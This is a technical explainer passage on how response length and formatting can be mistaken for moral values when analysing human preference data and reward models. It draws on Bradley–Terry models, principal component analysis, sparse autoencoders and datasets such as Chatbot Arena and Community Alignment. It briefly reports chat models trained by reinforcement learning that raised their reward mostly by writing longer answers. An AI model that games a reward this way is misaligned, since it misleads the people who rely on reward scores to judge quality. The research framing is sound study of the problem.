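# Response length and style as false value dimensions in human preference data

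## What is a latent dimension of preference, and when is it a style artifact?

Developers train AI chat systems partly on records of which responses people prefer. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the one they prefer. The prompt, the responses and that label make up a preference pair. Public collections of these pairs are large. For example, Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries.

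Researchers also study these records to learn what people care about. They represent each response as an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar content and manner near one another, and search the embeddings for latent dimensions. A latent dimension is a direction in that space, or a learned factor, that researchers infer from the data without labelling it in advance. Someone then has to inspect it and name it, for example "safety", "humour" or "respect for tradition". The name may be wrong, because the strongest dimension may follow a style feature, which is a property of how a response expresses its content, such as length, formatting, hedging or tone. A style artifact is a latent dimension that someone has interpreted as a value although a style feature accounts for it, so a dimension that tracks length and is named "length" is not an artifact.

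### One choice, several differences

MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of its prompts, which asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects physical discipline, and the other starts to list acceptable methods. Suppose the first is 300 words long, with bullet points on reward-based training, the second is a 60-word paragraph, and an annotator picks the first.

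The annotator may have chosen the response because they object to hitting animals, wanted more detail, found the bullets easier to scan, or for all of these reasons. The label records only which response won, not why. Asking a thousand more people to judge the same pair would give a precise estimate of how often the first response wins, but it still wouldn't show why they preferred it.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which links choices like this one to scores:

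P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the reward score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers train a reward model on preference pairs to produce these scores, adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

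Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, spell out how a score becomes a direction. The last layer of a typical reward model is linear, so that r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), with φ(x, y) the embedding of response y and w a vector of weights. The lead of A over B is then w · z, where

z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)

is the embedding difference. A preference becomes the direction w, and a pair fits that preference when z points the same way for the chosen response. Whatever the two responses have in common largely cancels out of z.

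The ambiguity in the pet example can be stated exactly if z is reduced to two numbers, the difference in length L and the difference in moral stance S, so that the probability of choosing A is σ(aL + bS). If the stricter response is always longer, by an amount proportional to the difference in stance, then S = cL and the probability becomes σ((a + bc)L). The data then determine only the sum a + bc, so an annotator who cares only about length (b = 0) and one who cares only about stance (a = 0) can produce identical records. In real datasets, length and stance are imperfectly correlated, so an analyst can estimate a and b separately, but the estimates depend on the minority of pairs that depart from this pattern.

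Testing the model on new pairs from the same source gives little protection. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) pointed out that a learned reward can score almost perfectly on held-out labels by relying on nuisance variables that happen to correlate with the real causes. The new pairs contain the same correlation, so the failure appears later, when a developer optimises a system against the reward and the correlation breaks.

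The remedy, in principle, is to vary the features separately. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write responses on opposite sides of a value question and then rewrite each in contrasting styles, verbose or concise, warm or cold, so that either stance could appear in either style. They used synthetic text because, they note, collections of real human choices lack a ground truth about which value or style preference drove a choice. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues on similar grounds for deliberately controlling the underlying factors when collecting preference data, instead of following the usual practice of taking whatever users type and models return.

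### Three directions that go by the name "leading"

Papers on preference data speak of the "first", "top" or "leading" dimension, and they can mean quite different things.

The response-variation direction is the unit vector u that maximises the variance of u · z, which makes it the direction along which the paired responses differ most. It is computed without the labels. Swapping A and B in any pair changes the sign of z but not its size along u. The shared preference direction is the vector w that best predicts the pooled choices of all annotators. The disagreement direction is the one on which annotators' weights differ most when each annotator has their own.

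The direction of largest variance can also be the one that best predicts preference. Luo and colleagues call it "the most informative" direction, and it had the highest overall accuracy of the components they tested, but they say the link between variance and preference is approximate. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots. In a quarter of the pairs, one response was brief and direct while the other included explanation, but this difference moved the win rate by about one percentage point.

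The directions of response variation, shared preference and disagreement can each concern style or value regardless of the other two, so an analyst who shows that one concerns a value still has to check the others. For example, a terse model and a talkative one might answer every prompt. If annotators all choose the response that condemns cruelty, and split over whether they like bullet points when neither response does, then the response-variation direction is length, the shared preference direction is a moral judgment, and the disagreement direction is formatting. If a single model instead writes equally long arguments for and against hunting, and annotators mostly vote for whichever is easier to read, the responses vary in the value they express, but the shared preference is about style.

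The same dimension can also describe both the average preference and how individuals differ from it. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, studied how individuals depart from the average when rating faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. For faces, people differed in how much weight they gave to shared dimensions, but Higashi could not detect anyone weighting them the opposite way. For artworks, the average taste lay along an abstract–figurative dimension. Individual weights varied continuously along that same dimension, and 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population. That share was much smaller when a different group judged the same works, so it reflects who the raters were rather than the art. For text, Movva and colleagues report that the preference for lists over prose paragraphs in Community Alignment is both among the strongest on average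 and the most divisive.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Annotators can choose between two responses based on a value only if the responses differ on it. Movva and colleagues therefore separate measurable from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature that varies within pairs, so choices could reveal a preference about it. Measurable preferences depend on the prompts and responses, and an analyst can list them before collecting any labels. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response annotators chose.

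Zhang, Milli and colleagues give an example of a value that is lost at the first stage, when a model writes the candidate responses. Some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidates offer secular comfort, the labels can't reveal this difference, however many are collected. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in the values they preferred, while 21 language models answering in English expressed almost entirely secular and self-expressive values. When the researchers drew four candidates for a prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Length, by contrast, differs in almost any pair of responses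 without deliberate effort to vary it.

Inferring a value from an expressed preference needs just as much care. Movva and colleagues estimate expressed preferences with a regression that holds word count constant, and they state that the features it finds need not be causes. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. The annotators were probably penalising irrelevance rather than showing indifference to the environment. Three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest that someone who asks for an elegant outfit for a formal event does not want to be told about renting clothes. Labelling this feature "environmental values" would therefore have been wrong, even though it concerns a topic rather than length.

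### Five reasons why length can predict choice

Suppose, then, that longer responses win more often in some dataset. At least five different things could be going on.

Annotators may use length as a shortcut for judging quality. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for collecting votes on chatbot answers, warns that some users may not read both responses carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting instead. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who read longer explanations of a model's answer grew more confident in the answer but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment measured confidence, not choices between responses, so it makes the shortcut plausible but doesn't show how many preference labels result from it.

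Annotators may instead prefer a longer response because it contains more useful material. This is hard to distinguish from using length as a shortcut for judging quality, even in an experiment built for the purpose. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases. The researchers then regenerated the weaker output to make it longer than the excellent one and asked returning annotators to judge again. They concede that the result cannot isolate a bias towards length, because the longer version may contain more useful analysis and regeneration may change its quality in other ways.

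Personal taste is a third possibility. In another MultiPref prompt, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response takes 356 words and the other 53, and neither length is a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined pairs on which annotators disagreed and attributed such cases to individual taste. They observe that people often differ in how much detail they want, even where annotators as a group tend to prefer longer responses.

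Length can also be a trait of the model that wrote the response. If a more accurate model happens to be wordy, annotators who choose only for accuracy will still appear to favour long answers. This can easily happen when each pair compares two different models, as on compar:IA. It should matter less in Community Alignment, where a single model writes all the candidate responses to a prompt.

Finally, the fault may lie in how the data was processed. If a limit on output length cut some responses off mid-sentence, annotators would reject them for being unfinished, but a file that recorded only word counts would show a preference for length. Deliberate filtering can also distort the data. HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs, originally left out samples on which annotators strongly disagreed. Since verbosity is a common source of disagreement, the filtered version probably shows more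 consensus about length than the annotators had.

Only some of these are errors. An annotator who meant to judge the content but took a shortcut has made an error by their own standards, and truncation is an error in the data. An annotator who chooses a response because it tells them more, or because they like short answers, has done the job well. When length is merely correlated with model quality, the error occurs only if an analyst concludes that people chose responses for their length. *compar:IA* makes the related point that many of these effects reflect ordinary human judgment and are therefore difficult to eliminate when collecting votes.

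A taste for brevity is a real preference, and a system that ignores it serves its user badly, but it is not a moral or political value. Ghate and colleagues distinguish values, which they describe as moral and cultural beliefs, from style preferences, which concern characteristics of communication such as tone and verbosity. Two people who disagree about abortion may both want three sentences, and a system can satisfy both without changing the position it presents. There is some evidence that the two kinds of preference divide people differently. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that the preference for prose or lists varied with age, education and gender, but they detected no significant difference by politics. Annotators did differ by politics on whether they wanted cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical detail. The two kinds of preference can overlap,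 since a person may want short, plain answers because they believe officials and experts should speak so that everyone can follow. In that case the value is the belief, and word count alone is poor evidence for it.

### What a wrong name costs

A developer could extract the leading dimension from pairs like the one about pets, call it "concern for animals", and give users a control to turn it up or down, so that the system can serve people with different values. But if the dimension actually tracks length, a user who turns it down gets a shorter answer with the same moral stance. A careless evaluation would still count the control as a success, because answers visibly change when someone moves it.

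Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of attempts to represent differing human views in AI systems, offer a test that would catch the mistake. Let P₀ be the system's default distribution of answers, Pₛ its distribution when steered towards a group, and P_H the distribution of answers that people in that group really give. With D as a measure of distance between distributions, compute

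Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(Pₛ, P_H)

A positive Δ means that steering brought the system closer to those people. If the answers are stances on disciplining animals, a control that changes only word count leaves Δ near zero, however much it changes the text. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a component that predicts comparisons well need not correspond to a stable value or a social group, and they recommend checking value labels with people.

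Confusing style with values can also deprive users of something they asked for. Ghate and colleagues gave six reward models and language-model judges a profile of a user's values and style preferences, then offered two responses. One matched the user's values but not their style, and the other matched their style but fit their values less well. The models favoured style by a margin of about 33% when not told which to prioritise. The responses were synthetic and the models are no longer recent, so the size of the gap may have changed. A user with traditional views who likes concise answers would have received concise answers more reliably than answers that matched those views, and a developer who scored "preference satisfaction" as a single number might not have noticed.

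Naming a dimension correctly also has practical uses. Annotators disagreed about whether they preferred lists or paragraphs, and Movva and colleagues labeled this preference as formatting and adjusted predictions to each annotator on that feature alone. This slightly improved predictions of later choices, by up to 1.1% on their accuracy measure. They chose the feature partly because adapting it poses few risks, whereas adapting political content to each user could leave people in an echo chamber.

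## How strongly do length and formatting predict what people choose?

The simplest test of length is to guess that the annotator chose the longer response in every preference pair and count how often the guess is right. If length has no relation to preference, the guess is right 50% of the time. In practice, even the best predictor scores well below 100%, because annotators disagree with one another and many pairs are close. Reward models that use the whole text correctly predict roughly 60% to 80% of the labels in the datasets below, so 60% would be a strong result for length alone.

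### Length in the labels and in the reward model

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of length at several stages of training a chat model, from the labels to the finished system, using three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons by human annotators of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs that a language model wrote when told to produce one good reply and one bad one, so its labels involve no human choice.

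| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Annotators | Upvotes | Automatic |
| Longer response preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the trained reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain due to longer outputs | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
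| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Length predicted the labels only modestly. Annotators chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets in which they compared answers directly. The reward model trained on those labels still ranked responses largely by length. When Singhal and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72.

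These two figures are compatible, because a correlation does not measure how much people care about length. If a reward model added 0.001 points per word and ignored everything else, its scores would correlate perfectly with length, yet under the Bradley–Terry model a response that is 100 words longer would have only a 52.5% chance of winning. A high correlation therefore means that the reward model learned little else that separates responses. Singhal and colleagues saw signs of this during training. The reward model gave the two responses in most pairs similar scores. Where the scores differed widely, the longer response usually scored higher, even in most of the cases where the shorter one was labelled as preferred.

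They then used each reward model to train a chat model, by reinforcement learning, to write responses that score highly. The responses grew longer. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from this, the researchers sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. If band b contains n_b responses and the average reward within it rose by ΔR_b, the part of the gain that longer responses cannot explain is

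Σ n_b ΔR_b / Σ n_b

On WebGPT, gains within length bands made up 2% of the total gain, and the shift towards longer responses made up the other 98%. This split is uncertain because average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, so few bands contained responses from both before and after training. In a second run, with a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, responses averaged 120 tokens and length still accounted for about 85% of the gain. Length's share was much lower on Stack, probably because responses there were already close to the length limit before training.

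In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one based only on length:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

Here len(y) is the length of response y in tokens and L is a target, set between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. The reward is highest when the response is exactly L tokens long. Chat models trained this way beat the original model about as often as those trained on the learned reward (last two rows of the table). However, the judges were language models standing in for human annotators, and the researchers caution that such judges may favour longer responses. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the reward models, which added little beyond measuring length, than about people.

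Training on length also changed other features of the responses. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the original model gave longer text than training on length (141 tokens against 118) but won fewer comparisons (48% against 56%). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the original model prevented repetitive padding and pushed the chat model towards more descriptive answers.

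These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, which are far behind current systems. Later researchers have examined people's choices more directly and looked at formatting as well as length.

### Formatting in Chatbot Arena votes

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted formatting features in 49,865 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, with responses from more than 70 models. The chosen responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Every feature it counted was also more common in the chosen responses.

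| Feature | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Minimum win rate when only one response has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.61% | 4.54% | 63% |
| List | 38.84% | 31.67% | 55% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.52% | 15.77% | 54% |
| Emoji | 0.73% | 0.62% | 54% |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | 7.30% | 6.45% | 53% |
| Link | 1.20% | 1.08% | 53% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Let p be the share of chosen responses that have a feature, q the share of rejected responses that have it, and b the share of pairs in which both do. Only the chosen response has the feature in p − b of the pairs, and only the rejected response has it in q − b. When just one response has the feature, that response therefore wins at a rate of

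(p − b) / (p + q − 2b)

Because p is larger than q, this rate is lowest when b is zero, where it equals p / (p + q). The true rate for lists is probably well above this minimum, since lists are common enough that both responses in a pair often contain one. If both had a list in 20% of pairs, for example, a response with a list would beat one without one 62% of the time.

Bold text has the clearest advantage. Emojis and links are too rare to support a strong conclusion. About 364 chosen responses and 309 rejected ones contained an emoji. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred emojis and links when it acted as the judge, and they conclude that people do not share this preference.

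These are raw counts, so they do not isolate the effect of formatting. Longer answers have more room for lists, so users who only wanted fuller answers would also appear to like lists. Formatting, like length, can also depend on which model wrote the response. Chatbot Arena's operators have since introduced a ranking that adjusts for style. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also compared responses that were identical apart from one formatting feature, but they used AI models as judges.

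### Formatting effects at equal length

Movva and colleagues separated formatting from length by holding the difference in word count constant. They also used the data to choose which features to examine, instead of drawing up a list in advance.

They first calculate the embedding difference for each pair, here a vector of 1,536 numbers, and train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features and learns to reconstruct the original from them. Theirs has 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A positive value means response A has more of the feature, a negative value means response B does, and zero means the feature does not distinguish them. This step does not use the labels, so it finds measurable preferences rather than expressed ones.

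The features don't have names yet, so for each one, a language model looks at five pairs with large values and describes how the two responses differ. Another language model then reads 300 new pairs and marks which response fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if these marks correlate with its values by more than chance would explain. They still treat the descriptions as starting points and recommend reading examples, since a short phrase rarely captures everything a feature responds to.

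The final step is a logistic regression, run separately for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how the feature relates to choice among pairs with the same difference in length. Movva and colleagues convert the result into a change in win rate, which is easier to read. This is the predicted chance that A wins when A has more of the feature, minus the predicted chance that A wins when B has more of it.

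In Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) raised the win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, the largest drop for any feature in that dataset. This effect was also larger than the 36-point gain for answering directly and staying on topic.

The 48-point gap means that the bulleted response won about 74% of the time and the one in paragraphs about 26%. Movva and colleagues randomly assigned which response was A, so when the responses are equally long, A's win rate when it has more of a feature and its win rate when B has more should add up to 100%. A 19-point gap therefore corresponds to win rates of about 59.5% and 40.5%.

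How well a feature predicts choices across a dataset also depends on how often it varies. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request put a response at a 31-point disadvantage, a larger effect than that of Markdown. But only 16% of pairs differed in whether a response refused, while 45% differed in Markdown, so Markdown predicts more of the choices overall. An analyst who always picked the response with more Markdown, and tossed a coin when there was no difference, would be right about 54.3% of the time. Picking the response that did not refuse, and otherwise tossing a coin, would be right only about 52.5% of the time.

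Controlling for word count rules out only one alternative explanation. Each regression includes a single feature, so the estimate for Markdown also includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany Markdown, such as which model wrote the response. Community Alignment used a single model, so content is the more likely confounder there. Its annotators also favoured actionable steps over abstract advice about mindset by 17 points, and steps are easy to format as bullet points. Some of the 48 points may therefore reflect a preference for concrete advice.

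Movva and colleagues also measured how well all the features together predict people's choices. They used AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which A won than to one in which B won, where 0.5 is chance. Across seven datasets, the features reached a mean AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text, or about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. The features include refusals and humour, for example, as well as stylistic features, so the result isn't a measure of style alone. It also applies mainly to questions of taste and opinion, because the researchers filtered out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

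Some evidence suggests that the features correspond to annotators' own reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. When a language model compared 5,000 of them with the features active in each pair, 60.4% matched, compared with 33.3% for randomly selected inactive features. People are not always accurate about why they chose something, so this supports the feature descriptions but doesn't prove that the features caused the choices.

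### Datasets in which length predicts very little

Length appears to matter least in Community Alignment, where formatting had its 48-point effect. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted one shared preference direction for all annotators, along with an adjustment for each individual. To check whether the shared direction was simply length, they tested length alone on 66,540 held-out pairs. Annotators chose the response with more words 50.83% of the time and the response with more characters 49.58% of the time.

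The word-count result differs significantly from chance (p = 0.008), but the character-count result does not (p = 0.22). With this many pairs, even an effect too small to be useful can be significant. Guessing by word count would give about eight more correct answers per thousand pairs than tossing a coin.

Eldagla and colleagues do not name the dataset alongside these figures, but it is almost certainly Community Alignment, because the length check is part of an analysis of 941 annotators from that dataset. The other dataset of human choices in their paper, PRISM, contains conversations on value-laden topics with participants in 75 countries and has only 15,754 held-out pairs. The length result should not be read as applying to PRISM.

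For the same annotators, the shared direction predicted about 68% of held-out choices, so they were far from choosing at random. A preference for longer answers cannot explain what they had in common.

Length is also a weak predictor in HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people compared an assistant's replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) examined its 160,800 training pairs and found that chosen responses were on average only 2.87 words, or 16 characters, longer than rejected ones. In most pairs the difference was close to zero.

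Oprea and Bâra also found that giving a reward model the length of each response, in addition to the text, raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.77. They attribute such gains to interactions, in which a feature matters in some contexts and not in others. For example, an extra paragraph might help when someone asks for advice and hurt when the assistant should decline a request. An average across all pairs would largely miss both effects.

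### Why formatting can matter where length does not

Bullet points and word counts are related, but the relationship depends on how the models write. Suppose that annotators care only about format and choose a bulleted response over one in paragraphs with probability w. Suppose also that the bulleted response is the longer one in a share q of these pairs. The longer response then wins with probability

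qw + (1 − q)(1 − w) = ½ + 2(q − ½)(w − ½)

In Community Alignment, the bulleted response's win rate, w, is about 0.74. At that rate, if bulleted responses are longer in 60% of pairs, the longer response wins 54.8% of the time. If they are longer in 40%, it wins 45.2% of the time, and if they are longer in half, it wins 50% of the time, whatever the value of w. The annotators have the same taste in all three cases and do not care about length in any of them. A dataset can therefore appear to show a preference for long answers, short ones, or neither, purely because of how the models format their text.

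The same mechanism can hide a real preference for length. If bulleted responses tend to be shorter, annotators who like both bullet points and detail will often have to choose between them, and the longer response may win only about half the time. Eldagla and colleagues' result therefore rules out length as the main explanation for the shared direction, but it does not show that the annotators were indifferent to length.

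Guessing that the longer response wins also detects a length preference only if it consistently favors longer responses or consistently favors shorter ones. People who want about 200 words will choose the longer of two short answers and the shorter of two long ones. In a dataset with both kinds of pair, these choices can cancel out even though length influenced every one. Formatting seems less prone to this because, although a reader may object to too many bullet points, the comparison is more often between a response with them and one without.

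The two figures also come from different sets of pairs. The estimate of about 74% for bullet points comes from pairs in which the responses differed in format. The 50.83% for word count covers all the held-out pairs, and a gap of five words counts as much as a gap of 300. If annotators noticed only large gaps, the many small ones would pull the overall figure towards 50%. Formatting probably predicts choice better than length in Community Alignment, but by less than these two figures suggest.

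### Why a length effect does not carry over to another dataset

How researchers collect responses affects what annotators can choose between. The annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, with settings that encourage varied output, while Community Alignment's came from one model asked for diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses varied more in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's varied more in topic and were fairly consistent in style. An estimate of how length affects choice would therefore reflect a different mix of pairs in each dataset, even if the same people had labelled both.

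Average response length also differs across the datasets, from 45 tokens in RLCD to 169 in WebGPT and 236 in Stack. Adding 50 tokens more than doubles the average RLCD response but lengthens the average Stack response by only about a fifth, so a single coefficient for "50 more tokens" would assign the same effect to both changes. The labels also mean different things across the three datasets, since a Stack Exchange reader can upvote an answer without comparing it with the other answer in the pair.

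Preferences also vary by setting. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets, and estimated each feature's effect at equal response length. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Chatbot Arena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's users strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's participants, whom the researchers had encouraged to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, disliked informality more than any other feature in the comparison. The effect of hedging also differed between datasets. The preference for structured formatting was more consistent. It appeared across the datasets, though its size varied and some annotators had the opposite preference.

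Even data from the same site can change as models change. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues analysed, fewer than 8% of responses contained bold text, and between 30% and 40% contained a list. Movva and colleagues used larger and more recent releases from the site, in which the two responses differed in Markdown formatting in 45% of pairs. The measures are not identical, since Markdown also includes headings. But an estimate of the effect of length based on the older votes, when bold text was rare, may not hold for the newer ones.

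## Why can style come first even when people choose on values?

The way researchers collect responses can change how well length or formatting predicts choices, even when annotators' tastes stay the same. It can affect latent dimensions even more, because some extraction methods make almost no use of what people chose. Luo and colleagues apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to embedding differences. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a small set of reward functions to people's choices and weights them separately for each user. Style can come first under either method, but for different reasons.

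### Principal component analysis of embedding differences

Luo and colleagues start from about 550,000 preference pairs. For each pair they take the embedding difference with the chosen response first:

z = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)

The first principal component corresponds to the response-variation direction. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on, until there are as many components as numbers in the embedding (2,048 or 4,096 for the models discussed). Each component u then serves as a reward model that gives response y the score u · φ(x, y).

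A label determines only whether a pair enters as z or −z, and principal component analysis works from the products of pairs of coordinates, averaged over the dataset and arranged in a matrix:

M = E[zzᵀ]

E is the average over all pairs. Since (−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ, reversing a label does not change M. An analyst could reverse every label, or assign the labels by coin toss, and get the same M.

The labels do affect the average embedding difference, μ = E[z]. If people usually choose the longer response, for example, μ points towards greater length. But principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average from every vector, and Luo and colleagues assume data that someone has centred in this way. The covariance matrix of the centred data is

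C = M − μμᵀ

so the labels affect the components only through the term that centring subtracts. Along a direction u, centring lowers the variance by (u · μ)². The reduction is largest where chosen responses differ most, on average, from rejected ones. Agreement among annotators therefore moves a direction down the ranking, if it moves it at all.

Some of the labels in this collection came from GPT models rather than people. That would matter a good deal to anyone training a reward model on the labels, but it makes little difference to the components.

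### An example with two features

Suppose that the responses in a pair differ in only two ways, in length (L) and in how far they express some value (V). In suitable units, the length difference has variance 9, the value difference has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9, which is a correlation of 0.3. Annotators always choose the response that expresses more of the value and pay no attention to length. Then

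M = [ 9, 0.9 ; 0.9, 1 ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The variances along the two components are the eigenvalues of M, which solve

(9 − λ)(1 − λ) − 0.9² = 0

and equal 9.1 and 0.9. The first component therefore holds 91% of the variance. It points in the direction (9, 1)/√82, or about (0.99, 0.11), which is six degrees away from pure length.

An analyst who checked this component against the labels would find that it predicts them. If L and V are jointly normal, and a component has correlation ρ with V, the two have the same sign with probability

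½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

The first component has a ρ of 0.33, so it predicts about 61% of choices. This would not look suspicious, because the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT had a similar accuracy of 61.5%. But the component predicts choices only because longer responses happen to express slightly more of the value. The second component explains 9% of the variance and predicts 89% of choices.

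The components stay the same if the annotators choose on something else, and only their accuracy changes:

| What annotators choose on | Accuracy of first component | Accuracy of second component |
|---|---|---|
| Value alone | 61% | 89% |
| Length alone | 99% | 51% |
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% |

These figures use M, which is not centred. When annotators choose on value, centring makes length slightly more dominant. The chosen response has, on average, 0.80 more units of the value and 0.72 more units of length than the rejected one. Subtracting these averages reduces the variance of V from 1 to 0.36 but that of L only from 9 to 8.48. The first component then accounts for 96% of the variance and lies about two degrees from pure length.

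The first component also depends on the units of L and V. If the analyst rescaled them to have equal variance, the first component would weight them equally and predict 80% of choices. In a real embedding, though, no single coordinate holds length or a value, so the analyst would have to find each one before rescaling it. Their scales depend on the model that produced the embedding. If a model placed opposite moral stances far apart, and long and short versions of the same answer close together, the value could come first.

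### Does reward learning lead to the same direction?

Luo and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that links principal components to the direction a reward model would learn. They begin with the Bradley–Terry objective and add a penalty on large weights, with λ > 0 now standing for the strength of the penalty:

J(w) = E[log σ(w · z)] − λ‖w‖²

At the maximum, the gradient of J is zero:

E[(1 − σ(w · z)) z] − 2λw = 0

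They then approximate 1 − σ(t) by ½ + ct for small t, leaving c as an unspecified constant. On centred data the ½ contributes nothing, because it multiplies E[z], and what remains is

Cw = (2λ/c) w

This has the same form as the equation that defines the principal components, so it appears to show that reward learning arrives at one of them.

The argument depends on the sign of c. The logistic function has a slope of ¼ at zero, so 1 − σ(t) is approximately ½ − t/4 there, and c is −¼. The equation becomes Cw = −8λw. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are variances, so they cannot be negative, and the only solution is w = 0.

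The same conclusion holds without the approximation. The function log σ is concave, which means that its average over a set of numbers is never higher than its value at the average of those numbers. On centred data, then,

E[log σ(w · z)] ≤ log σ(w · E[z]) = log σ(0) = log ½

Setting w to zero reaches this limit, and the penalty makes every other w worse. The best Bradley–Terry model of centred data gives every response the same score, because centring removes the chosen response's average advantage in every direction.

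Luo and colleagues also state the problem with w fixed at length 1, which rules out w = 0. Near zero, log σ(t) is approximately −log 2 + t/2 − t²/8. Averaged over centred data, the objective is then about

−log 2 − (wᵀCw)/8

which is highest in the direction of *least* variance. This approximation holds only when differences in score are small, but it gives no reason to prefer the first component.

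If the analyst does not centre the data, the labels come back in through μ. The same approximation gives

w ≈ 2(M + 8λI)⁻¹ μ

where I is the identity matrix. Here M appears as an inverse, so greater variance along a direction reduces the weight on it. In the two-feature example with a light penalty, w points in the direction (0, 1), which is the value with no length at all. A regression on the choices would recover what annotators cared about from the same pairs that gave length as the first principal component.

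Luo and colleagues call the link only approximate because principal component analysis, unlike preference learning, is unsupervised. They also note that the sign is arbitrary, so anyone using a component has to consider both u and −u. The analysis can show that responses differ in length without showing whether people prefer long or short ones.

The first component's high accuracy in Luo and colleagues' tests may come from a correlation, as it does for length in the example, but labels also influenced their method in two other ways. Two of the three networks that supplied embeddings had already been trained as reward models, so earlier preference labels had shaped the embedding space before they looked for components in it. They also weighted the components by how well each one fitted 5 or 15 labelled examples, to adapt to a particular kind of preference.

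This last step can raise scores even with random directions. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, an ordinary reward model built on the smaller of the two networks scored 73.3%. Weighting 100 random directions by their fit to the examples raised the score to 78.7%, and weighting 100 principal components raised it to 81.4%, so random directions were enough for about two thirds of the improvement. With the larger network, random directions brought no improvement, while the components raised the score from 87.1% to 88.5%. The components can clearly be useful in a weighted mixture, but a good score for the mixture is weak evidence that the leading component is a preference.

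### Low-rank factorisation with weights for each user

LoRe adapts an idea from recommender systems. It treats preferences as a table with a row for every user, a column for every possible response, and in each cell the reward that user would give that response. Most cells are unknown, but if people's tastes combine a few underlying patterns, an analyst can fill in the table from a small number of comparisons. There are too many possible responses to list, so Bose and colleagues learn the patterns as functions of an embedding.

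A pretrained reward model first turns each response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, which stays fixed. A matrix G with B rows then converts the embedding into B scores, called basis rewards. Each user i has a vector of B weights, wᵢ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1. The user's own reward is the weighted average of the basis rewards:

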